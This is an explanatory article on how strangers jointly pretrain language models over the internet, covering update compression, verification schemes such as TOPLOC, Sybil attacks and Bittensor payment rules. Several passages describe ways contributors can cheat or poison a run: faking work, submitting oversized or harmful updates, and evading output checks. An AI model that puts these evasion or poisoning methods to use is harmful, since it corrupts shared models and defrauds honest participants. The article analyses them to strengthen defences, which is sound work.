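# Trust and verification in permissionless pretraining of language models

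## How strangers can train one language model together

Permissionless pretraining trains a language model on computers that belong to many separate owners, communicate over the ordinary internet, and join without individual approval. Most large models come instead from a single company running its own data centre. Permissionless runs are recent and few. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe one that they believe was the first. It produced a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and paid participants in a cryptocurrency token according to how useful their work appeared to be. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later run that produced a model with 72 billion parameters. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports another, in which 330 machines,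 mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days.

Here, a contributor is a person or firm that supplies computers to such a run, and a validator is a participant that checks and scores what contributors send in.

### Pretraining, loss and gradients

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers gather a very large body of text, run the model over it, and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Nobody has to label the text by hand because, as lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) point out, the correct next word is the one that occurs in the text.

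The loss measures how bad the model's predictions are. For each token, the training software takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes the negative logarithm of that probability, then averages the results over many tokens. A model that was certain and right every time would have a loss of zero. The small research models mentioned below reach a loss of about 2.7, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of roughly 7 percent on (geometric) average. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.7 is a perplexity of about 15. Lower values are better for both.

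A gradient contains one number for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. In one training step, an optimiser, usually an algorithm called AdamW, uses the gradient to move every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining consists of very many such steps.

### Why ordinary training needs a data centre

Training on one processor would take far too long, so engineers divide the work. In the most common arrangement, data parallelism, each device (or group of devices) has a copy of the model and computes a gradient from a different slice of the text. The devices then exchange and average their gradients before updating their copies, so the copies stay identical. Because a gradient has one number for each model parameter, a list as long as the model crosses the network at every step. The largest models do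 not fit on one device, and splitting them across several adds more traffic within each step.

Avraham and colleagues say this requires links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few microseconds, identical processors, and an owner who can replace whatever breaks. Breakage is common. They cite Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 processors and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Because the processors advance in lockstep, a single failure can stall all the others. The operator copes by saving the model often, keeping spare machines, and restarting.

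Home internet connections are far too slow for exchanging the full gradients of a large model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical consumer upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, one exchange of gradients for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 exchanges in a full training run would take about 5,000 years.

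Another advantage of a data centre is that one operator owns every machine, so the owner has nothing to gain from faking the work.

### One round of training over the internet

Workers can get around the bandwidth problem by communicating rarely. In *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), each worker takes H training steps alone before synchronizing with the others. In the main experiment, eight workers with H = 500 trained a model of 150 million parameters to a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training on the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30 and required 500 times more communication.

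This result somewhat overstates how well the method works. The models were tiny (60 to 400 million parameters), and later comparisons show that the method does worse as the number of workers grows. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 512 million parameters with 50 local steps. DiLoCo's loss was 2.81 with eight workers and 2.93 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. Epoch AI estimates that going from one worker to eight wastes about a third of the compute and, by naive extrapolation, that 10,000 workers would need six times as much compute as centralised training.

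Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo that Sarfi and colleagues designed to make messages smaller as well as less frequent.

Every contributor began round $t$ with an identical copy of the shared model, which Lidin and colleagues write as $\theta^{(t)}$. Contributor $r$ then trained alone on its assigned text for $H = 30$ steps, within a fixed window of 20 minutes. Each step covered 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, so each contributor processed nearly 12 million tokens per round. Contributors were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre processors, so the run, though permissionless, was in practice open only to people with access to such hardware.

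After 30 steps the contributor's copy had moved away from the shared model, to $\theta_r^{(t,H)}$. The difference between the two is the pseudo-gradient:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

Like a gradient, it has one entry per parameter, but it combines thirty training steps rather than one. Each entry is the parameter's value before training minus its value after. If training moved a parameter from 0.50 to 0.48, the entry is 0.02, and subtracting 0.02 from that parameter in the shared copy makes the same change.

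The full list would be far too big to send, so the contributor compressed it and kept a record of what the compression left out:

$$\widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta\, e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

$$e_r^{(t+1)} = \beta\, e_r^{(t)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

Top-k keeps the k largest entries (in absolute value) of each block of the list and drops the rest. Q rounds the kept entries to very few bits. The term $e_r^{(t)}$ is the error-feedback buffer, each contributor's own running total of what it has computed but not yet sent. The factor $\beta$, which was 0.95, shrinks the old total slightly each round. Because of the buffer, small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Suppose one entry is 0.003 every round and only entries above 0.01 are sent. The buffer grows to 0.003, then 0.0059, then 0.0086, and in the fourth round the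 total reaches 0.011 and is sent.

In tests by Sarfi and colleagues, sending only the largest 3 percent or so of the entries gave a loss of 2.70, while sending the same number chosen at random gave 2.98. Rounding the values to 2 bits instead of 32 did not measurably worsen the result, but rounding to 1 bit raised the loss to 4.79. With the largest entries and 2-bit values, SparseLoCo also reached a lower loss than uncompressed DiLoCo (2.70 against 2.76). Sarfi and colleagues attribute this to the buffer, which they say replaces DiLoCo's momentum, a memory of past updates that smooths training. Adding Top-k to DiLoCo while keeping its momentum made results much worse.

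Each contributor next uploaded its compressed update to its own space on Cloudflare R2, a commercial file-storage service, and published the details that others needed to read it. No two contributors had to connect to each other directly. The validator fetched and scored the submissions and announced which ones, up to 20, would count. The run rescaled these relative to their median size, so that one abnormally large update could not swamp the rest. Every contributor then downloaded the selected updates and applied the same two lines of arithmetic:

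$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \widehat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \alpha\, \Delta^{(t)}$$

Here R is the number of updates in the average and $\alpha$ is a step size, equal to 1 for most of the run. Combining updates this way is called aggregation. Everyone applied the same files to the same starting point, so all the copies were identical again and the next round could begin without a central machine sending out the new model.

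### The compression sum

SparseLoCo cuts the list of changes into blocks of 4,096 entries. At 32 bits per entry, an uncompressed block takes 131,072 bits. In Covenant-72B, each contributor kept 64 entries per block and used 2 bits for each entry's value and 12 bits for its position (2¹² = 4,096). A compressed block therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times less than an uncompressed one.

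For the whole model of 72.7 billion parameters, this shrinks each message from about 291 gigabytes to about 2 gigabytes. At the home upload speed above, sending it would take under five minutes instead of nearly eleven hours. Downloads are larger, because each contributor fetches all the selected updates. Because contributors also take thirty local steps between exchanges, they upload more than 4,000 times less data than in ordinary training, which exchanges gradients at every step.

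The compression ratio of 146 is measured against 32-bit entries. For a run that already rounds its entries to 8 bits, the ratio would be about 37. Most of the compressed message consists of positions, which take 12 bits each, though the theoretical minimum is about 7.4. Reaching that minimum would raise the ratio of 146 to nearly 220. Lidin and colleagues judged in 2026 that approaching it added too much overhead, but Sarfi and colleagues report a packing scheme that comes close with negligible overhead.

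### Splitting the model instead

In the design above, each contributor has a complete copy of the model. In Pluralis-8B, the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, the organisers instead cut the model into seven pipeline stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and each contributor's machine had only one. A coordinating program, which needs no graphics card, sends text to a machine with the first stage, receives the intermediate results (activations), passes them to a machine with the second stage, and so on until the last stage produces the loss. Gradients then travel back along the same route. The system compresses this traffic about a hundredfold, and machines with the same stage occasionally average a small part of their weights so that they do not drift apart. This design lets a consumer graphics card help train a model too large for it, and an outside contributor never has the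 whole model. Pluralis, the company behind the run, saved checkpoints of the stages to cloud storage, so it could presumably assemble the whole model. Because contributors return intermediate results for a few layers rather than an update to the whole model, their work needs different checks.

### What an update does not reveal

An update in Covenant-72B is a list of about 1.1 billion numbers with their positions. A validator cannot tell from the list alone whether the numbers came from real training. It could repeat a contributor's work and compare the results, but repeating everyone's work would take as much hardware as all the contributors have, and a validator with that much hardware would not need them. Any practical check therefore has to use much less computation than the work it checks, which means leaving something unexamined.

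Judging a contribution involves four separate questions: whether the participant is distinct or one person under several names, whether they did any work, whether it was the prescribed work on the assigned data with the agreed settings, and whether the result helped the model. In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues distinguish the last two. Verification methods establish that someone carried out an exact computation, whereas their own scheme rewards usefulness and leaves contributors free to improve on the recipe. A submission can meet any one of the four criteria and fail another, as some typical examples show.

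| Submission | Distinct participant? | Work done? | Prescribed work? | Helps the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training on the assigned text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, though a single test is noisy |
| A copy of another contributor's update | Yes | No | No | Appears to, if tested alone |
| One real update sent in under ten names | No | Once | Once | Once, but it gets ten times its due weight |
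| Training on more text than required | Yes | Yes | No | Often more than honest work |
| Training on text with harmful examples mixed in | Yes | Yes | No | Appears to, on ordinary text |

People who send bad submissions also have different motives. An idle participant wants to be paid without doing the computation, and copies a neighbour's update or sends in filler. A greedy one may do real work but cheat to be paid more, for instance by registering the same machines many times (a Sybil attack). A hostile one wants to damage the model or plant something in it, and may not care about payment. Engineers often call all of these participants, along with honest people whose machines malfunction, Byzantine, meaning that they may depart from the protocol for any reason.

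The distinction matters because an open run influences its participants mainly through payment. Cutting a cheat's future rewards makes sense against idle or greedy participants, who want money, but it does little against a hostile one who needs to succeed only once. Lidin and colleagues give the example of a single update with enormous values, which could wreck the average before the scoring system could react. An organiser can avoid much of this trouble with a whitelisted run, in which contributors are chosen or approved in advance, as they were in the earlier large efforts to train models over the internet.

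## Runs that choose their contributors: INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2 and Psyche

An organiser who approves contributors in advance controls who may join a run. There are four other powers: assigning text to each contributor, scoring the submissions, combining them into the shared model, and changing the rules, whether by altering the software or data or by ending the run. An organiser can open any of these five powers to outsiders and keep the rest. "Permissionless" generally refers only to joining, so one company may still hold the other four powers in a permissionless run.

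Three projects divided the permissions differently. Prime Intellect, which rents out processors and writes software for distributed training, organised INTELLECT-1 in 2024 and INTELLECT-2 in 2025. Nous Research, which develops openly released models, built a network called Psyche and used it for a run called Consilience.

| Permission | INTELLECT-1 | INTELLECT-2 | Psyche (Consilience) |
|---|---|---|---|
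| Joining | Partner companies, and people who rented approved machines from Prime Intellect | Anyone with suitable hardware, after an invitation from Prime Intellect's server | Providers that Nous Research screened |
| Assigning data | Prime Intellect | A fixed formula, which validators re-ran | A random seed from a program on a blockchain |
| Scoring | Nobody | Prime Intellect's validators | Contributors confirmed that results had arrived, but had no working test of whether they were right |
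| Combining the work | The contributors' machines together | Prime Intellect's training cluster | Each contributor's machine separately |
| Changing the rules | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Nous Research |

### INTELLECT-1

The INTELLECT-1 run pretrained a 10-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) count 30 contributors in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. At its peak, the run used 112 Nvidia H100 processors, eight in each of 14 machines, on three continents. The machines trained with DiLoCo, taking 100 local steps (about 38 minutes) between exchanges.

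Some contributors were companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the research firm SemiAnalysis. But most of the 26 names in the acknowledgements are screen names, such as @oldmankotaro and primeprimeint1234. In *INTELLECT–1*, the post that announced the run, Prime Intellect invited "anyone" to contribute through its platform. Its *Rent & Contribute Compute* told contributors to select the INTELLECT-1 image (a ready-made copy of the training software), rent eight H100s, and wait for the machine to join. An option to contribute one's own hardware was "coming soon". Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* put the rental at about 20 dollars an hour.

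Lidin and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as whitelisted. They have an interest in doing so, because their claim to novelty depends on earlier runs having been closed. The label describes the hardware better than the contributors. Prime Intellect controlled which machines joined and what software came installed on them, but a pseudonymous stranger with money could apparently take part.

This arrangement let Prime Intellect do without most of what an open run needs. Jaghouar and colleagues thank contributors for machines they "generously provided" and discuss payment only as a future possibility, so an idle participant had nothing to gain by faking work. It also mattered little if one person posed as three contributors, because someone who rented three machines still supplied three machines' worth of work. The system gave every update equal weight and had no scoring step. Each machine sent a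 signal every two seconds, and the others dropped it after six seconds of silence, which could detect a crash but not a wrong update.

Trusting the contributors also made it possible to combine their updates with a ring all-reduce, a method that makes checking difficult. The machines formed a ring. Each received a running total for one slice of the update, added its own numbers and passed the total on, until every slice had gone all the way round. The machines then circulated the finished totals. With this method, the amount each machine sends hardly changes as more machines join. However, the machines mostly send each other partial sums, so no machine ever holds another's complete update, and a validator would have no individual updates to inspect. Covenant-72B's contributors uploaded their updates separately, which meant more downloading but allowed every submission to be inspected.

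Prime Intellect also kept control of the training run. About 80 percent of the way through, its engineers cut the share of code in the data from 20 to 10 percent and removed a mathematics dataset. When four of twelve machines dropped out at once and training became unstable, the engineers went back to a saved checkpoint.

### INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, so its results bear only indirectly on open pretraining. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The model attempted problems, software scored the attempts, and training made the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The project is relevant here because Prime Intellect opened one job to outsiders, kept the others for itself, and had a way to check the outsiders' work.

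*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which outside contributors, called inference workers, downloaded the current model and used it to answer mathematics and programming problems. Prime Intellect's validators checked the answers. The company's training cluster then updated the model using the accepted answers and sent out the new version through relay servers that the company also ran. Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 problems. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, with a deduction for missing a requested length.

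Writing answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so outsiders could supply most of the computing power without submitting updates to the model. The hardware requirement was also much lower than for INTELLECT-1. Prime Intellect wrote in its launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, that a machine with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough.

To join, a contributor installed software that checked the machine, sent its details to a directory and registered it on a blockchain ledger. The machine then waited until Prime Intellect's central server, the orchestrator, found it in the directory and sent a signed invitation. Jaghouar and colleagues say the wait hid the server's address from attackers, but Prime Intellect could also withhold invitations. A sample log in Prime Intellect's documentation for its compute pools shows a provider's stake of 200 tokens and a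 field called "whitelist status", but it is a general example and does not establish that INTELLECT-2 used a whitelist.

INTELLECT-2 probably had few contributors whom its developers didn't already know. Of the 18 names in its acknowledgements, eight also appear in INTELLECT-1's, and another matches a member of the development team. The trained model improved only slightly on QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions.

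### How the validators checked generated text

An inference worker could save money by running a smaller model, or a version of the required model with less precise numbers, and submitting its text as the required model's output. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this in *TOPLOC*.

1. While the model writes, its last layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in their tests, the list has 4,096 entries. Every 32 tokens, the worker's software picks the 128 entries with the largest absolute values and notes their positions.
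2. The software packs these 128 positions and values into a polynomial. Two points determine a straight line, and in the same way 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. If $i_j$ is a position and $v_j$ the value there, the polynomial $P$ satisfies

$$P(i_j \bmod m) = v_j \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, 128$$

   in modular integer arithmetic, where $m$ is a number chosen so that no two positions collide.

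3. The worker submits the text with the coefficients and $m$. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for the full hidden states.
4. A validator runs the finished text through the correct model and finds the 128 largest entries in its own hidden states at the same points.
5. At each of those positions, the validator evaluates the polynomial and compares the result with its own value.

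The two sets of values will not match exactly even if the worker is honest. Processors round differently and add numbers in different orders, and the small errors accumulate. Ong and colleagues chose the largest entries because rounding disturbs them least. Some entries near the cutoff still move in or out of the top 128, and the polynomial returns a meaningless value at a position the worker did not include.

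The test therefore allows some differences. A 16-bit number has a sign, an exponent, which gives its rough size as a power of two, and a mantissa, which gives the finer digits. The validator rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Among values whose exponents match, it also rejects the text if the mean difference between mantissas is above 10 or the median difference is above 8.

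In experiments across different processors and software, honest work never produced more than 28 exponent mismatches. Using the wrong model produced at least 125, and adding a hidden instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, produced at least 67. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they set the thresholds after looking at some of the same measurements, which weakens this evidence. Their comparisons between processors also used answers of 512 tokens, whereas INTELLECT-2 requested answers of up to 10,000, and rounding errors grow slowly with length. They expect small changes to a model, such as slight fine-tuning, to be much harder to detect.

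TOPLOC also fails to detect a worker who writes the answer with a model that needs less compute, then runs the correct model over it once to obtain valid hidden states. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Jaghouar and colleagues added other checks for this and similar ways of cheating.

| Way to cheat | Check in INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|
| Let a small model write the text | The correct model should give most of the chosen tokens a probability near 1. A second cluster near 0 suggests that another model chose them. |
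| Stop early to save computation | The answer must reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-text token that the model gave a probability above 0.1. |
| Pick easy problems or reuse old ones | A formula selects the problems from the worker's address, the training step and its number of submissions. The validator repeats the selection. |
| Report an absurd reward | The value must lie within set bounds. |
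| Send a file that crashes the trainer | The file must have the expected format. |

Workers whose files failed lost stake and their place in the run.

The check on rewards looks like the weakest. Workers scored their own answers, including by running programs the model had written, and Jaghouar and colleagues list no check on the scores except the bounds. A worker could use the right model, produce a wrong answer and report a reward of 1. None of the listed checks would catch this, and the training cluster would use the wrong answer as a good example. The validators could presumably catch much of this by rescoring a sample of answers.

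### Why text is easier to check than training

A model has to run about 5,000 times in sequence to write a 5,000-token answer, because each token depends on those before it. The processor spends much of that time moving the model's weights out of memory. A validator already has all the tokens, so it can process every position in a single pass. Jaghouar and colleagues put the speed-up at as much as 100 times. Validators can save more by checking a random sample of answers, because workers don't know which ones validators will check and so risk a penalty on every one. In INTELLECT-2, checking typically took less than a minute.

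This shortcut does not work for pretraining. Suppose a contributor takes 30 local steps and submits the total change. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a checker who has only the starting weights and the final update must repeat the steps in order, which takes as much computation as the original work. The contributor could send the weights after every step, so that a checker could re-run a few random steps or all of them in parallel. But each set of weights would be as large as an uncompressed update, about 291 gigabytes for Covenant-72B.

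The correct result is also less clear in training. In INTELLECT-2, every worker started from a published file whose checksum (a short fingerprint) it could verify, and the rounding errors that mattered arose while producing one answer. In training, the errors from each step carry over into the weights that the next step uses.

### Psyche

Nous Research's Psyche moves much of an organiser's routine work to Solana, a public blockchain. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the coordinator as a smart contract, a program that the blockchain's computers run, each holding a copy of its records. The contract keeps the list of participants, moves the run from one phase to the next, and supplies the random seed that determines who trains on which data.

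In Psyche, contributors join at the start of an epoch, a block of perhaps 500 training steps. They download the model and then train much as in Covenant-72B, except that they send compressed updates directly to one another at every step. The compression method, DisTrO, can reduce each transmitted value to its position and sign.

The coordinator also picks some contributors at random as witnesses, who report which updates reached them. To keep the reports small, they use Bloom filters, which start as rows of zeros. For each update that arrives, several hash functions, which turn a file into a number, select places in the row, and the software sets those places to 1. Anyone can later check the places for a particular update. If any is 0, the witness did not record that update, and if all are 1, it almost certainly did. The run pauses if too few witnesses report.

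A witness's report shows only that an update arrived, so a contributor could send random numbers in the correct format and witnesses would still record them as received. Nous Research planned a separate check in which contributors repeat some of each other's work and compare results, but wrote that a practical version was "still an open problem". Even honest results can differ, because of the usual rounding differences and because compressed updates depend partly on each machine's own copy of the model, which varies slightly between machines.

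Nous Research proposes comparing two updates with three measures. The Jaccard index gives the overlap between the entries they contain, Hamming distance counts the places where they differ, and Manhattan distance adds up the differences in value. It argues that an attacker could fool any one measure but would struggle to fool all three. Nous Research has to set the tolerance for differences by measuring how much honest machines disagree. If the tolerance is too strict, the system rejects honest contributors, and if it is too loose, an attacker can push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. Nous Research considers it an open empirical question how much influence an attacker could have within the tolerance.

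Psyche had no working check, so it restricted who could join. In *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, Nous Research said it would whitelist computers for the test network, screen their providers centrally, and move to permissionless participation "over time". OAK Research's *Nous Research and Psyche, the open-source, decentralized AI revolution* dates the announcement to 27 January 2025. Psyche thus automated data assignment and record-keeping before it admitted strangers, whereas INTELLECT-2 let strangers apply while one company ran nearly everything else.

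Consilience, the first run on the network, was to train a model with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. In their 2026 report, Lidin and colleagues describe the run as whitelisted and evaluate a checkpoint trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, 6 percent of the plan. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, an undated post, Nous Research presented Consilience as proof that the method worked at scale and announced several smaller experiments in parallel. It also planned to use Psyche to train a new version of Hermes, its main model series, from a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance. The company wrote that smart contracts would coordinate these runs with "no human intermediary", but it did not specify who could contribute, and smart contracts can also coordinate a whitelisted run. Nous Research still chose the models and the data and decided when the network moved on to new runs.

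### The case for vetting, and its costs

Vetting contributors saves the computation that would otherwise go to checking their updates. If checking an update means recomputing it, checking one in ten adds about 10 percent to the computation needed for training, and a contributor who cheats occasionally may still go undetected.

Choosing contributors also gives the organiser remedies that software cannot provide. An organiser can sue a company that breaks a contract, or tell others what it did, whereas someone behind an anonymous account can lose a stake and open another account. Before Consilience, Nous Research trained a 15-billion-parameter model with computers from Oracle, Lambda Labs and other established providers, which would have had a lot to lose by sabotaging the run. Knowing the hardware also makes a run easier to schedule. Every INTELLECT-1 machine had eight processors of the same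 type, so all could finish their 100 steps at about the same time.

The main drawback of choosing contributors is a smaller pool of computers. In the INTELLECT-1 report, Jaghouar and colleagues note that Bitcoin's network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years, and suggest that payment could draw similar resources into training. An organiser who approves machines one by one is unlikely to reach that scale. But payment could safely attract strangers to Bitcoin because miners search for a number that passes a mathematical test, and anyone can confirm a winning number almost instantly. Pretraining has no such quick check, which is an important weakness in the comparison.

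Vetting also concentrates power, since whoever keeps the list can exclude people or come under pressure to do so. And it examines contributors before they join, so it offers little protection if they later behave badly, or if someone else takes over their machines. INTELLECT-1 would have been exposed in several ways:

- A contributor could have submitted a harmful update, and the system would have averaged it in. The 8-bit rounding clipped entries more than six standard deviations from the average of their block. But if someone multiplied an entire update by a thousand, the standard deviation would grow a thousandfold too, and nothing extra would be clipped.
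- A machine in the ring could have altered the running totals that passed through it, and so tampered with other people's work as well as its own.
- New machines copied the model directly from an existing contributor. Jaghouar and colleagues describe no integrity check on that copy, although INTELLECT-2 later had one for its model files.
- Several contributors could have left together, which did enough damage by accident to force the return to a checkpoint.

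Jaghouar and colleagues report no sabotage in INTELLECT-1, and the loss fell steadily. This is evidence against crude attacks, which would probably have visibly disrupted training, but much weaker evidence against subtle ones, because nobody was examining the individual updates.

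## Sybil attacks: one participant posing as many

An organiser who approves contributors one by one knows roughly how many people are taking part. An open run has only a count of accounts, and one person can open many. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this practice after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

A participant who poses as many in a training run may want more pay than the same machines would earn under one name, or more weight in the average that updates the shared model. A payment rule can make extra identities unprofitable without limiting their weight.

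### Douceur's result

Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, asked how a computer on a network can tell whether two strangers are different people. It can trust an authority that certifies identities, test the strangers itself, or accept strangers whom existing participants vouch for. He proved that the last two methods fail except under conditions he considered unrealistic for a large network.

Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, so a test has to use up something scarce. Douceur suggested bandwidth (reply within a short interval), storage (keep a large block of data that cannot be compressed) and computation. In his computational test, the tester sends a random number $y$, and the applicant must find $x$ and $z$ such that

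$$\text{hash}(x \,|\, y \,|\, z) \text{ ends in } n \text{ zero bits}$$

As in Bitcoin mining, finding an answer takes trial and error and checking it takes a single hash. Each extra zero bit doubles the expected work. Douceur then proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant that the system admits can pass as ρ participants. At Covenant-72B's minimum of eight processors each, a company with 800 could appear as 100 contributors.
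- If the tests happen at different times, one machine can pass them one after another, and the number of false identities has no limit.
- If a newcomer needs q vouchers, attackers who can obtain q identities can then vouch for as many more as they like.
- If honest participants do not coordinate when they run their tests, an attacker with one machine can show a different identity to each group of q testers. With 100 honest testers and five vouchers required, that makes 20 identities.

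Systems that seem to work without an authority often depend on one indirectly. Douceur's examples include networks that identify computers by internet address, which rely on the body that allocates addresses, and networks that identify them by keys built into hardware, which rely on the manufacturer. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covers 90 later papers, about half of which either propose certification or describe the problem without offering a solution.

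Under Douceur's limits, a system cannot stop a participant with enough resources from using many identities. It can still require each identity to have the resources of a real participant, if it tests everyone at once and keeps doing so. Douceur objected that continuous testing would use up resources meant for other work, but in pretraining, the work itself could be the test. Because Covenant-72B's contributors all trained at once, ten identities that each did their own training would have needed ten sets of machines. But the test works only if validators can tell whether each identity really trained.

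### Three ways to make identities expensive

A run can require a fee for each identity, or a stake that the participant may lose. This is easy to enforce, but the charge is the same for an honest newcomer as for a rich attacker's tenth false identity. The charge discourages extra identities only when it exceeds what each one is worth to its owner.

A run can require proof of hardware, which is evidence that each identity has its own machine, such as a speed test or an attestation (a statement signed by the processor). This evidence can show that ten machines exist, but not that they have ten different owners. Attestation also reintroduces a trusted authority, the chip maker.

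A permissionless network can also require proof of work. One machine can solve many registration puzzles in turn, so a stronger form requires every identity to do separate training in every round, but this is much harder to check.

### How Bittensor registers participants

Both runs that Lidin and colleagues describe used Bittensor, a blockchain divided into separate markets called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Covenant-72B used Subnet 3. According to *Mining*, Bittensor's guide for contributors (which it calls miners), a participant pays for a numbered slot in a subnet and attaches a cryptographic key, the hotkey, to it. Each hotkey can hold only one slot per subnet, but anyone can generate more hotkeys, so this rule does not stop one person from holding several slots.

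The registration fee floats between a floor and a ceiling, by default 0.0005 and 100 TAO (Bittensor's token). Each registration raises the fee by 26 percent, and the fee halves every 360 blocks, or about 72 minutes. If it starts at 1 TAO, ten registrations in quick succession would cost about 35 TAO. But the fee takes only 24 minutes to return to 1 TAO after a single registration, so Douceur's timing problem remains in a milder form: an attacker who registered every 24 minutes would pay 10 TAO in total and finish in under four hours, if nobody else registered.

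A subnet has 256 slots by default. When all are full, each new registration evicts the participant that earns least. When possible, the blockchain protects newly registered participants from eviction, for about 13.7 hours by default. Idle false identities therefore tend to lose their slots, but false identities that earn a little can push out weak honest contributors.

Bittensor's *Registration burn* acknowledges that the fee cannot influence behaviour after registration, because the miner has nothing left to lose. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* describes an optional remedy that turns up to 95 percent of the fee into a deposit, which the miner recovers only by earning rewards. If validators conclude that a miner is cheating, they stop scoring it, and the rest of its deposit stays frozen. *Miner collateral*, a guide from the Bittensor data site Taostats, confirms that the feature is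 live but off until a subnet's owner or the network's administrators enable it.

A price that is mostly deposit deters cheats less than an ordinary fee of the same amount. In Bittensor's example, the price is 10 TAO, of which 9 are a deposit, and the miner recovers 0.2 TAO of the deposit for every 1 TAO earned. A cheat breaks even after earning about 8.3 TAO, compared with 10 TAO under an ordinary fee. But because honest miners get most of their money back, an owner can charge a much higher price without driving them away.

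Bittensor also has versions of the other two methods. The collateral guide gives the example of a market for rented processors, where validators check how many machines a miner has and require a deposit for each machine. Bittensor's *network_pow_registration_allowed* describes a setting, off by default, that lets people register by solving a puzzle without paying TAO.

Validators register in the same way, but they also need a permit to score miners. According to Bittensor's *Validating*, the blockchain regularly gives permits to the participants with the most stake, counting tokens that others have delegated to them, and ignores anyone with less than the equivalent of about 1,000 TAO. Bittensor's *max_validators* gives a default maximum of 128 permits per subnet, while another Bittensor guide gives 64, leaving 192 slots for miners. A validator gains no voting power by splitting its stake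 across several identities, because the network weights scores by stake, so ten validators with 1,000 tokens each count the same as one with 10,000.

### When splitting up increases pay

Gauntlet, the system that scored and paid contributors in both runs, discourages multiple identities through its payment formula. The next section explains the score itself. For now, suppose that a contributor's score grows as compute to the power $a$, and that pay grows as the score to the power $c$. Someone with total compute $C$ who divides it equally among $n$ identities earns

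$$\text{total pay} \;\propto\; n\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{ac} = C^{ac}\, n^{\,1-ac}$$

Splitting into more identities raises total pay if $ac$ is less than 1, lowers it if $ac$ is greater than 1, and makes no difference if $ac$ is exactly 1. Lidin and colleagues chose $c = 2$ to encourage someone with 10 GPUs to combine them to produce one good update instead of registering ten times. The table gives the relative pay for those 10 GPUs.

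| How score grows with compute | One identity, 10 GPUs | Two identities, 5 GPUs each | Ten identities, 1 GPU each |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion ($a = 1$) | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| As the square root ($a = 0.5$) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| As the fourth root ($a = 0.25$) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 10 |

With $c = 2$, the formula discourages splitting only if doubling the compute raises the score by more than about 41 percent (the square root of 2). Lidin and colleagues do not report the actual increase. In their simulation, a contributor who trained on twice as much text clearly received a better rating, which shows that $a$ is above zero but not that it is above 0.5. The value of $a$ may be low at large scale, because extra text mostly makes an update less noisy, and more text helps little once the noise is small.

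Covenant-72B's published recipe fixed the amount of text each participant trained on per step. A contributor who followed the recipe and owned two suitable sets of machines could not use the second set under the same identity, but could have earned a second payment by registering a second identity. The run would still have received a real update for each payment.

The calculation omits several other features of the system:

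- It ignores registration fees and the limited number of slots, both of which count against splitting.
- Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score in the group before squaring. Take the square-root case, where one identity with 10 GPUs scores 3.16 and an identity with one GPU scores 1. If the lowest score in the group is 0.5, the single identity earns 7.1 and the ten together earn 2.5. If the lowest is −1, the single identity earns 17.3 and the ten earn 40. As the formula stands, an attacker might even bring about the second case by registering one more identity and making it perform terribly.
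- Gauntlet's scores depend on how contributors rank against one another, so no fixed value of $a$ describes them exactly.
- The calculation assumes that the identities divide the computation. If all ten could submit the same update, made with all 10 GPUs, each would earn 100 when $a = 1$, for a total of 1,000.

Reusing work across identities is the most serious of these, because squaring the scores does not protect against it. To counter this, Gauntlet assigns different text to each identity and checks whether its update reflects that text.

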